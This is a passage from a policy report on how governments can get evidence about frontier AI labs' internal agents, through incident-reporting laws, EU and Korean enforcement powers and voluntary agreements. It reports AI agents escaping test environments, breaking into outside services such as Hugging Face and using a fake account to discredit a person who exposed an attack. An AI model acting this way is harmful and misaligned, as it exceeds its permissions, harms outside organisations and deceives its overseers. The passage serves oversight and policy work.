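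The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so only the rule on deception could apply. OpenAI could argue that its agents broke through controls without deceiving anyone, or that the risk of catastrophe did not rise enough for the rule to apply. A regulator could answer that the exemption for tests doesn't help OpenAI, because the test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. If the rule did apply and OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, its report was due on August 4. The public can't check whether it filed one, because California's public records law exempts these reports.

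SB 53 also contains the closest thing in American law to a regular report on internal agents. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the same office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are also secret, and no outside auditor has to confirm the assessments. A lab could comply without stating how many agent sessions its monitor reviews. Still, the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and fines can reach $1 million per violation.

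New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its definition of an incident closely follows California's, but a developer has only 72 hours to report after determining that one has occurred.

The EU's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. The accompanying voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after a company learns that its model was involved. Under the code, OpenAI would have had until July 25 to report the Hugging Face break-in, ten days earlier than the deadline under California's law. The case that OpenAI had a duty to report is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, than for the research model, which it never sold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, xAI has signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

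| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | Death, injury or catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | California's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| SB 53, internal use | The company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
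| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Close to California's | 72 hours | New York State | A yearly report from a new state office |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No automatic publication |
| EU code of practice | As in the Act, with a specific deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | As in the Act | No automatic publication |

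Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the break-in as an example of the danger, but the bill's reporting rule would not have covered the July events. It would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The break-in began in a structured test, as did Anthropic's three incidents and AISI's. Any government drafting its own rule should avoid that exemption, or at least limit it to events that stay inside the test environment.

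### What would reach Delhi, Canberra or Nairobi

None of these laws requires a lab or a regulator to notify a government outside the EU. California's emergency office may pass reports to the governor, the state legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but foreign governments aren't on the list. Officials in all three capitals can read the anonymised yearly summary once it exists, and the safety frameworks that SB 53 makes large developers publish. Those frameworks have to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. They are useful for existence claims, but have the same limits as anything else a company writes about itself.

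The Australian government might hear from the US or UK government informally, because Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence network. The Indian and Kenyan governments can't expect this advantage.

A more promising route for all three is through the EU. The AI Act lets the European Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have an arrangement that adequately protects it. Such an arrangement could cover incident reports. India would get only what the AI Office had received, and the Commission has since had to question OpenAI and Anthropic itself about their incidents. But the arrangement would at least give India access to reports that labs were legally required to make.

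Governments can also collect reports from victims at home. Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 requires anyone who runs a computer system to report an attack to a national committee within 24 hours. Australia gives operators of critical infrastructure 12 hours to report the most serious attacks, and India also has a reporting rule. Unlike foreign labs, the people these laws bind are within the government's reach. But the laws fail when victims don't notice the attack, as happened with two of Anthropic's victims. Victims who do notice may still be unable to identify the attacker. Hugging Face employs AI specialists and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, but it didn't know whose model had broken in.

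A government could therefore ask each lab to promise that if an internal agent enters a computer in the country, the lab will tell the national cyber agency when it tells the victim. Keeping this promise would reveal no trade secrets. It would also help the lab reach victims who don't answer, since a national agency usually knows whom to call.

### What a small number of reports means

Suppose a lab has reported no incidents this year. Its safeguards may be excellent, or it may have failed to notice the incidents, or it may have noticed them and said nothing. The number of reports depends on all of these:

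reports = incidents × share detected × share of those reported

A hypothetical lab that has 40 incidents, detects four of them and reports two would file as many reports as a lab that has only two incidents and reports both. A ministry that ranked labs by how few incidents they reported would rate these two labs equally, and would rate both below a lab that reported none because it had stopped looking for them.

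Both ways a count can mislead occurred in 2026. Before July 23, Anthropic had disclosed none of its three break-ins because it did not know about them. It had mostly reviewed only samples of its test transcripts. OpenAI knew about the wiki but did not disclose it, and from outside the two cases looked the same.

Most of the disclosures came in the ten weeks or so after July 16, though the events they describe go back to October 2025. Greater capability may explain part of the rise in reports, but the labs were also searching their records for the first time and journalists were asking them questions. A graph of reports by month would therefore exaggerate how suddenly agents became dangerous that summer. A burst of reports can be a sign that a lab is honest and good at detecting incidents, and a government that punishes the first lab to report will get fewer reports from the rest.

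Officials can learn more from each report if they ask for a few extra numbers, such as how much activity the lab searched. Anthropic found six bad runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. AISI found ten among 122, or about one in 12. The rates differ by a factor of about 2,000, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's tests were that much safer, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and Anthropic believed that it had not. Both rates are still more useful than a count of "three incidents" alone, which doesn't show how common incidents were among the runs reviewed.

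The delay between an event and its discovery is also a useful measure. AISI took up to three days to discover an event, OpenAI took more than a week after the first break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic took up to three months. If a lab's typical delay falls from months to hours, its detection has probably improved, even if it reports more incidents.

With two separate lists of incidents, a government can even estimate how many are on neither. Biologists do this when they count fish by catching some, marking them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose a lab has recorded 20 incidents in a year, outsiders have found 12, and six appear on both lists. The lab has caught half of the outsiders' incidents, so it has probably caught about half of all of them:

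estimated total = 20 × 12 ÷ 6 = 40

The two lists together contain 26 different incidents, which leaves about 14 that nobody has found. The method assumes that each side finds incidents independently. But both will find the dramatic ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The lab could also cheat by adding an incident to its list after outsiders discovered it. The lab could rule this out by sending a hash of its private list to a foreign institute every month, as with its log. Any estimate today would be very rough because there are so few public cases, but the lists will grow.

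### Evidence the lab does not control

Each source outside the lab has evidence about a different part of what happened. A victim has its own records, which the lab can't edit. In the Hugging Face case, these records established the dates and helped to identify the attacker, and they will remain available if anyone disputes OpenAI's account. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face also published a 23-page account, to which OpenAI contributed. A national cyber agency that helps a victim in its own country should copy the victim's records early, because companies often delete logs after a few weeks.

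Researchers can find traces of agents on public websites, as the Nightingale Collective did on the wiki. They need no permission from the lab, and others can repeat their work if the site keeps its history. But they can see only agents that have reached the public internet, so they would miss one that sabotages a training run inside the lab.

Bystanders sometimes help by chance. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned the volunteer in the AISI case that the proposed code was malicious, and the agent then used a second fake account to discredit him. Demir could show that an attack was under way, but linking it to a government test required AISI's records. A national cyber agency could set up a public address for reports of suspicious agents at very little cost, which might help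 connect such sightings sooner.

Of these groups, only insiders are likely to know about an incident that never left the company. In late July, unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI was investigating further cases, CTech reported. One source said that no agents in those cases were believed to have escaped OpenAI's network. In a statement that same week, OpenAI mentioned a few outside accounts that its models had entered during other tests, so the source may have meant different cases or may have been wrong. A government can use a tip like this to decide what to ask about, but it needs documents or a second witness before basing a finding on the tip.

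The law protects such people only in part. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. They must reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates. The law doesn't protect reports to foreign governments or newspapers. An engineer in San Francisco who sends a monitoring report to the Australian government could lose their job, face a claim for breach of confidence and have no defence under this law.

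European whistleblower protection covers more people, including contractors and job applicants, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. The European AI Office has an online channel that accepts anonymous tips. The protection helps most if the insider works in Europe. Staff at a lab's Dublin office may have these rights but know little about research systems in California.

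A middle power that receives a tip from an American employee should therefore start by protecting that person. It can offer an encrypted channel, tell them to speak to a lawyer before sending documents, and point them to the authorities they can safely report to. It can then ask the lab a precise question in its own name, such as whether any agents were exempt from monitoring in June, without revealing that anyone prompted the question.

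## Laws that reach foreign labs in the European Union and South Korea

A lab can ignore a question from a foreign government unless a law obliges it to answer. A foreign government can't send inspectors into an office in San Francisco on its own authority, but it can decide what companies may sell within its borders, and it can make those sales conditional on evidence about work done elsewhere. Drug regulators have done this for years. If a factory in India turns away inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency can keep the factory's medicines out of the United States.

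Blocking sales is a more realistic threat than a fine for a country where the lab has no office or bank account, because American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines. The EU can threaten both, since the leading labs have customers and subsidiaries there. South Korea's AI Basic Act also applies to foreign companies, but gives officials much weaker powers.

### What the European Commission can demand

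The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2). The leading labs' main models are all general-purpose. A company outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps its technical documents and deals with the European AI Office (Article 54). If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning roughly that it could do harm across the whole EU, the company must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model (Article 55).

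These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce them, and it acts through the AI Office. A national regulator in Germany or France can only ask the Commission to act.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents the Act requires and any further information it needs to judge whether a company is complying. This is probably its most useful power for checking a claim such as "every internal agent session is logged, and at least 99% are reviewed by an automated monitor". It could ask for the lab's definition of a session, a list of exempt teams, a count of sessions from the computer-use records and the dates of any outages. The figures would still come from the lab, but the lab could be fined for a misleading answer, a risk that companies did not face when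 they answered the Future of Life Institute's survey.

If the documents aren't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists that advises the Commission can prompt an evaluation by sending it a formal alert. Sending an alert requires only a simple majority of the panel, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

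*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted by the European Commission in July, allows this access to include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can also make the lab switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. On paper, this is at least as much access as Anthropic has offered METR, and Anthropic could not withdraw it.

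However, Article 92 gives the Commission access to a model, and a lab could argue that its agent log and monitor are not part of one. The article mentions "internal safeguards" only as a subject for a preliminary dialogue between the AI Office and the lab, and the Act sets no fine for declining to talk. The Commission would have a stronger legal case if it demanded the monitoring records under Article 91. It could then use its access to the model to stage harmful behaviour and see how much the monitor flags, though no court has yet ruled on whether it may do so.

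The Commission may have difficulty finding independent experts. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with the lab, or with any other AI provider, over at least the previous 12 months, and the people who know the labs' internal systems best tend to have them. METR's access to Anthropic, for example, depends on one. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but a lab that wanted to delay an evaluation could object to it.

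Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, if there appears to be a violation, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. But withdrawing a model from Europe would not stop the lab's own staff from using it in California. Another part of Article 93 may be more useful for internal agents. If a lab offers measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding. For instance, a lab under pressure could commit to reporting its monitoring coverage every month.

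The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can fine a company for violating the Act, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. It must first show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and give the company at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

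### What the code of practice asks about internal use

The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission had experts draw up a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. The code deals with internal use more directly than the Act does. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes the relevant passages. Companies that sign must send the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, describing how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also describe any plans to use AI to develop the model further over the next six months.

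Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing or using it only if the risks are acceptable. The abilities they must look for include automating AI research. This should give the AI Office a fair idea of what a lab's internal agents do, but less idea of how well the lab monitors them. A lab could truthfully write that staff use a model for "monitored coding work" without stating what share of sessions the monitor covers.

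The code also requires outside evaluators to test models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. These evaluators mainly examine what a model can do, and the code relies on internal checks for the company's wider risk management. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), a signatory must decide who will assess whether its risk management is adequate and have the results reported to its board, but it doesn't have to hire an outside auditor. The paper also found that outside checks of frontier labs largely missed the risks of using a model internally before release.

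The companies that have signed the whole code include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and France's Mistral. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code gives the Commission a list of specific promises to check signatories against, and the Commission must take those promises into account when it sets a fine. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, recommended this approach to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. He was less confident about market restrictions, because a company can say it has replaced the offending model with a different one.

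### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first big test of these powers concerns the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to Soares, the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers by September 21. The requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release.

The European Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 about loss-of-control incidents, according to the Commission's page on the panel. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told the panel that one of the questions was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. A company that falsely answers this question about its internal safeguards can now be fined.

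Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. A government without such a law would have had to accept the voluntary documents or drop the inquiry.

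The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU. It can demand the name of the service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", but Australian or Kenyan officials can't.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the proceedings could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, the Commission had not announced any proceedings. The reports don't mention Google, although Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test.

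The known break-ins at outside organisations took place between April and July, when the labs already had duties under the Act but the Commission couldn't yet fine them. The labs may argue that it can't punish them for that period. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure continued after August 2, such as a risk assessment that still left out the chance of an escape. An incomplete answer to one of its autumn requests would be even easier to punish.

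### Whether tests and internal use fall under the Act

A more basic defence for the labs is that the AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a model is released. Lawyers disagree about this, and both sides can cite passages in the Act.

Those who think the Act doesn't apply start from its purpose. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that it is "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in seems to fit these exclusions well.

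The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. For a model that a company does sell, this is convincing, since the code of practice also covers the period before release. It would help the Commission with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model from the break-in that OpenAI does sell. A model that never leaves the company needs a different argument, which Pistillo sets out in detail. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

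1. A lab builds the model into a working system, such as a coding agent, and gives it to its staff.
2. Under Article 3(11), supplying a system "for own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service.
3. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model counts as placed on the market once its maker builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service.
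4. The duties therefore apply to the model, even though no customer ever gets it.

The weakest point is the condition "in the Union", which is probably met if a lab's engineers in Dublin or Paris use the agent. If only its staff in California do, the Commission would need another argument, perhaps that people in Europe use what the agent produces. Recital 97 also contains an exception for models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service and don't affect anyone's rights. A lab could try to rely on this exception, but its case would be harder to argue if its agents write most of the code behind its products.

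Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly by comparing it with EU chemicals law, which limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than a tonne of a substance a year. On that reading, small experiments on deliberately flawed models would qualify, but agents that help to build the next commercial model would not. A court might instead compare the exemption with EU data protection law, which treats scientific research broadly and includes privately funded work.

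Article 2(8) doesn't exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to collect data. OpenAI believed that its test was sealed off, so the AI agent's break-in at a real company looks more like an accident during a laboratory test than testing in real world conditions.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the law. That seems right for agents that staff use in their everyday work. The argument that the Act does not apply is much stronger for an unreleased model inside a security test. The Commission could therefore lose a case about the summer's incidents and still have good grounds for asking how a lab monitors the coding agents its staff use.

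The Commission can also avoid much of the dispute by asking about a model that is on the market. If internal agents helped train that model or test its safety, a fault in the agents could have made the model more dangerous. Asking how the lab supervised the agents would then be part of checking the model's risk assessment. Stanciuc reports a related argument from people familiar with the matter that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

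The Commission already seems to be acting on its broad view. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May. OpenAI's models had left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If the Act didn't cover tests at all, OpenAI would have had nothing to report. But the Court of Justice has the final word, and a ruling could take years.

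### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law took effect on January 22, 2026, and applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if its worldwide revenue was at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year, if its AI services brought in at least 10 billion won, or if it averaged a million or more daily users in Korea. The representative submits the company's safety documents to the science ministry. If the representative breaks the law in doing this job, the company is responsible.

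The safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 calculations that meet other conditions, including ones on how advanced they are and how seriously they could affect people. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the ministry the results. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, inspect the company's premises and order the company to stop or correct the violation.

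| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign companies covered | Those that place a model on the EU market | Those whose conduct affects Korean users or the Korean market |
| Local representative | Every provider outside the EU must appoint one, with an exception for some open models | Large providers without a Korean office must appoint one |
| Trigger for the main safety duties | More than 10^25 calculations, or a decision by the Commission | At least 10^26 calculations, plus further conditions |
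| Evidence officials can demand | Documents, other information and access to the model | Documents and inspection of business premises |
| Strongest order | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Stop or correct a violation |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

A fine of $20,000 would be too small to deter a frontier lab. The ministry can impose it only for failing to appoint a representative, failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, or disobeying an order. A lab that neglected its safety duties would therefore not be fined unless it also ignored an order to correct the problem. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year, covering 2026, during which it would not impose fines and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death.

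The right to inspect premises is of limited use because officials can visit a lab's office in Seoul, but the agent logs are probably on computers in the United States. The law is also aimed at companies that develop AI and provide it to others, so a lab could argue that a system it uses only internally doesn't affect Korean users. So far, South Korea has mainly gained a responsible person for officials to contact and a legal basis for asking about safety.

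### Models below the computing thresholds

Both laws use training compute as a sign of how dangerous a model could be. Regulators like this measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, but it can be a poor guide. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations in training, and that some of these models had advanced the frontier.

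How many laws cover such a model depends on how far under 10^26 it is, so the table uses three invented examples.

| Law | Model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations | Model trained with 5 × 10^25 | Model trained with 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Only if the Commission decides so | Covered | Covered |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, safety duties | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it meets the further conditions |
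| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

South Korea's safety duties therefore don't cover most of the year's Claude models, and California's definition of a frontier model doesn't seem to cover them either. California counts later fine-tuning toward the compute total, so some models might exceed the threshold if Kaplan's figures leave that out. Anthropic comes under SB 53 if it has trained one model above the threshold, or has started to. But the law's incident rules concern frontier models, so Anthropic might have no duty to tell California if a model below the threshold deceived the company to escape its controls.

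The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers any of these models that used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that level. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, test results and reach in the EU market. A model that only a lab's own staff use has no reach in the market, but the Commission could rely on its test results if it knew the model existed.

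A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. Suppose labs need only a third as much computing each year to reach the same level of ability. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2025 would take about 7 × 10^25 in 2026, below the Korean and American thresholds. By 2028, an equally capable model would take about 7 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold too.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a model meets a computing threshold. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models had typically been too high. In the EU, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold, but the company does the calculation itself.

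For internal agents, a law could avoid much of this problem by applying to companies instead of models. A lab usually runs one logging and monitoring system for agents based on several models, and replaces the models every few months. The law could cover any company that sells AI services in the country and spends more than a certain amount a year on developing AI. California already uses revenue to decide which companies must submit summaries about internal use. A law based on spending would cover a company's efficient models that used little computing power, as well as models it never released.

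### What a smaller market could copy

A country with a small market can't expect labs to give it the same access as the EU. As an invented example, suppose a lab earns $30 million a year in profit there, and giving a team of foreign inspectors the same access as employees would cost it $2 million a year. The lab could afford this for one government, but it would expect others to ask for the same, and 20 such teams would cost $40 million. It might leave the first country to deter the rest. A demand that costs the lab almost nothing wouldn't create this problem, however many governments copied it.

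A small country could therefore require labs to give it the safety documents they already give to other governments. For example, a company that files a risk report on a model with the AI Office would have to send New Zealand's government a copy within a week. The company's lawyers would already have checked the report, and a false statement in it could already lead to a fine in Europe. Small countries' drug agencies often rely on European or American assessments in a similar way. New Zealand would have to protect the documents, and the lab might still remove trade secrets from them.

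Several features of the European and Korean laws would also be cheap to copy:

- A named representative in the country, who must answer questions by a deadline.
- A power to demand specific records, with a penalty for misleading answers.
- A power to make a lab's promises binding, so that a lab can settle a dispute by agreeing to regular reports.

A new law should also say explicitly that it covers internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include use within a company. But relying on that interpretation leaves room for years of argument, as the EU is discovering. SB 53 refers to internal use directly, and another legislature could do the same in one sentence.

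Some countries will soon have the chance to require answers from labs by law. South Korea and Vietnam already have laws that treat AI as a product, and Canada and Brazil have proposed them, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026). India's government is planning its own law, and its market is large enough that it could reasonably ask labs for more than copies of documents. Smaller countries could agree on a common set of questions, so that a lab would have to leave all their markets to avoid answering.

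### Withdrawal and retaliation

Technology companies sometimes leave a market or withhold products from it. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 because a new law would have made it pay publishers. In 2024 it held back some of its AI models from the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation. But when the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy, made changes and restored it within about a month. Italy has a larger market than most middle powers, and the authority had asked for changes that OpenAI could make quickly.

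Carrying out a threat to block sales would also defeat its purpose. If the lab leaves the market, the government loses its power to demand records while the lab's internal agents keep running, and hospitals and businesses lose a tool they may depend on. A government should therefore avoid penalties that escalate quickly to a ban, and reserve a ban for a lab that refuses to answer at all.

Retaliation by the US government may be the greater danger, because it could affect industries unrelated to AI. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. Canada dropped its digital services tax that June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In a trade agreement that November, South Korea promised that its rules on digital services would not discriminate against American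 companies. A Korean minister who wanted to raise the $20,000 fine would have to consider how the US government might interpret that promise.

The EU can withstand such pressure better than most governments, but it isn't immune. A smaller government can lower the risk by applying the same rules to Chinese, European and domestic companies, as the Commission did when it sent its first requests to providers around the world. It can also ask for records instead of money, which makes it harder to present the law as a tax on American success. Anthropic would find it embarrassing to ask Washington to punish a country for requesting a count of agent sessions, because its own chief executive wants American law to put evaluators inside labs.

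Even so, the US government could intervene directly, as it did with its June export-control order against Anthropic. It might try to stop a lab from giving foreign officials detailed information about its security. The lab would then have to break either American law or the foreign one, and it would almost certainly follow American law. A foreign law should include a way to avoid this conflict, such as letting an American official confirm the figures or accepting a report from an evaluator already inside the lab.

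## Australia's agreement with Anthropic and the joint tests led from Singapore

A government that has no suitable law, or doesn't want to risk a dispute with Washington, can ask labs to cooperate voluntarily. Australia did this in April 2026, when it signed a memorandum with Anthropic. It had already joined Singapore, Britain and others in testing AI models, which governments can do without a lab's help if the models are on the market. Australian officials have gained contacts and experience from the memorandum and the tests, but there is no public sign that they have gained evidence about any lab's internal safeguards.

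### What Anthropic promised Australia

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, signed the memorandum in Canberra on April 1, 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) is short and mostly concerns data centres, energy, start-ups, training and the use of AI in public services. Its main safety clause provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute, to build a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. The memorandum doesn't mention internal agents, logs, monitoring, incident reports or access to unreleased models.

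The memorandum is also "not intended to have legal effect" and commits neither side to any future arrangement, so Australia would have no legal claim against Anthropic if the company stopped cooperating.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it would share its findings on the capabilities and risks of new models and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The memorandum contains neither promise. Ayres kept closer to the memorandum, stating that it sets out Anthropic's "intent" to work with the institute on understanding the most advanced capabilities. An Australian official who wants a joint evaluation should therefore quote Anthropic's announcement rather than the memorandum.

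Officials expected more detailed agreements to follow. A ministerial briefing on the meeting with Amodei, released in September under Australia's freedom-of-information law (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), described the memorandum as similar to a "head agreement", under which departments might later negotiate specific arrangements with Anthropic, for instance on AI safety. In March the two sides were also discussing a confidentiality deed. Deeds are normally binding, so Australia may have taken on a legal duty to keep Anthropic's secrets while Anthropic had no duty to share any. Neither a signed deed nor a detailed safety arrangement is public.

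The briefing lists Anthropic's investment in Australia first among the government's aims for the meeting. That priority is normal for an industry department, but a government competing for data centres may hesitate to ask a potential investor how many of its agents run without monitoring.

### Japan's agreement with Anthropic and Australia's with Britain

Anthropic compared the Australian memorandum to its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, which it credited with giving governments early access and technical information. The comparison helps only a little, because those arrangements differ considerably. The US and British institutes test models before release. The summary in Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) describes only an exchange of information and good practice on how companies evaluate their models. Anthropic likewise mentioned evaluation methods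 and tracking trends in the field in its post on the Japanese agreement. Japan may receive models through some other channel, but neither account mentions one.

Australia's agreement with Britain links the two countries' institutes (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security*, 2026).

| | Australia and Anthropic | Japan and Anthropic | Australia and Britain |
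|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed April 1, 2026 | Signed October 29, 2025 | Announced May 25, 2026 |
| Safety content | Technical exchanges on capabilities and risks | Exchange of information on methods for evaluating models | Sharing information on capabilities, risks and testing, plus joint research |
| Legal effect | None intended | Not stated in the published summary | Not stated in the published overview |
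| Internal agents or safeguards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the summary | Not mentioned in the overview |

### What Britain can pass on

The agreement with Britain may help Australia more than the one with Anthropic, because the British institute already has access to several labs' models. How much it helps depends on what Britain is allowed to share.

Britain can freely share anything it owns, such as its test software, test questions and advice on hiring, which could save a new institute a year or more of work. Results from an unreleased model are harder to share, because the lab supplied the model under terms that aren't public and that probably limit who may see the results. English law can also protect information received in confidence, even without a written contract. The Australian and British governments can't cancel a duty Britain owes to OpenAI or Anthropic, so they would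 need the lab's consent. If the information came from a US agency, Britain would normally need that agency's permission as well.

Australia could ask each lab for standing permission to read the full British report whenever Britain tests one of the lab's models, which would take the lab little extra work. Australia could make consent easier to obtain by first showing that it can keep the labs' information confidential. Its freedom-of-information law exempts material that officials receive in confidence, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources used that exemption to withhold whole pages of the Anthropic papers.

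### What Australia cannot recheck

Even if Australia received everything, it would have trouble checking whether the British results were right. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI ran the model through simulated hacking tests. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt by itself.

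Australian testers could run similar simulations on the version of the model that OpenAI sells, but its filters would be on. If they saw fewer attacks, they couldn't tell whether the British result was wrong or the filters were working. They could instead ask for the British transcripts and regrade a random sample. This would catch scoring mistakes, but not flaws in how the British team set up the test.

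Like other tests of models, this one also leaves open whether OpenAI's own monitors would catch an internal agent doing the same thing.

A partner can also stop work without warning. UK AISI suspended its riskiest hacking tests after its agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in July. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A country that relied only on UK AISI would have received no new findings of that kind for about two months.

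The British institute's fixes are also useful to Australia. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring its tests while they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. An institute that tests agents has to contain and monitor them, much as a lab does, so staff who have built such a system and seen one fail will know what to ask a lab about its safeguards.

### Australia's institute and the Medicare incident

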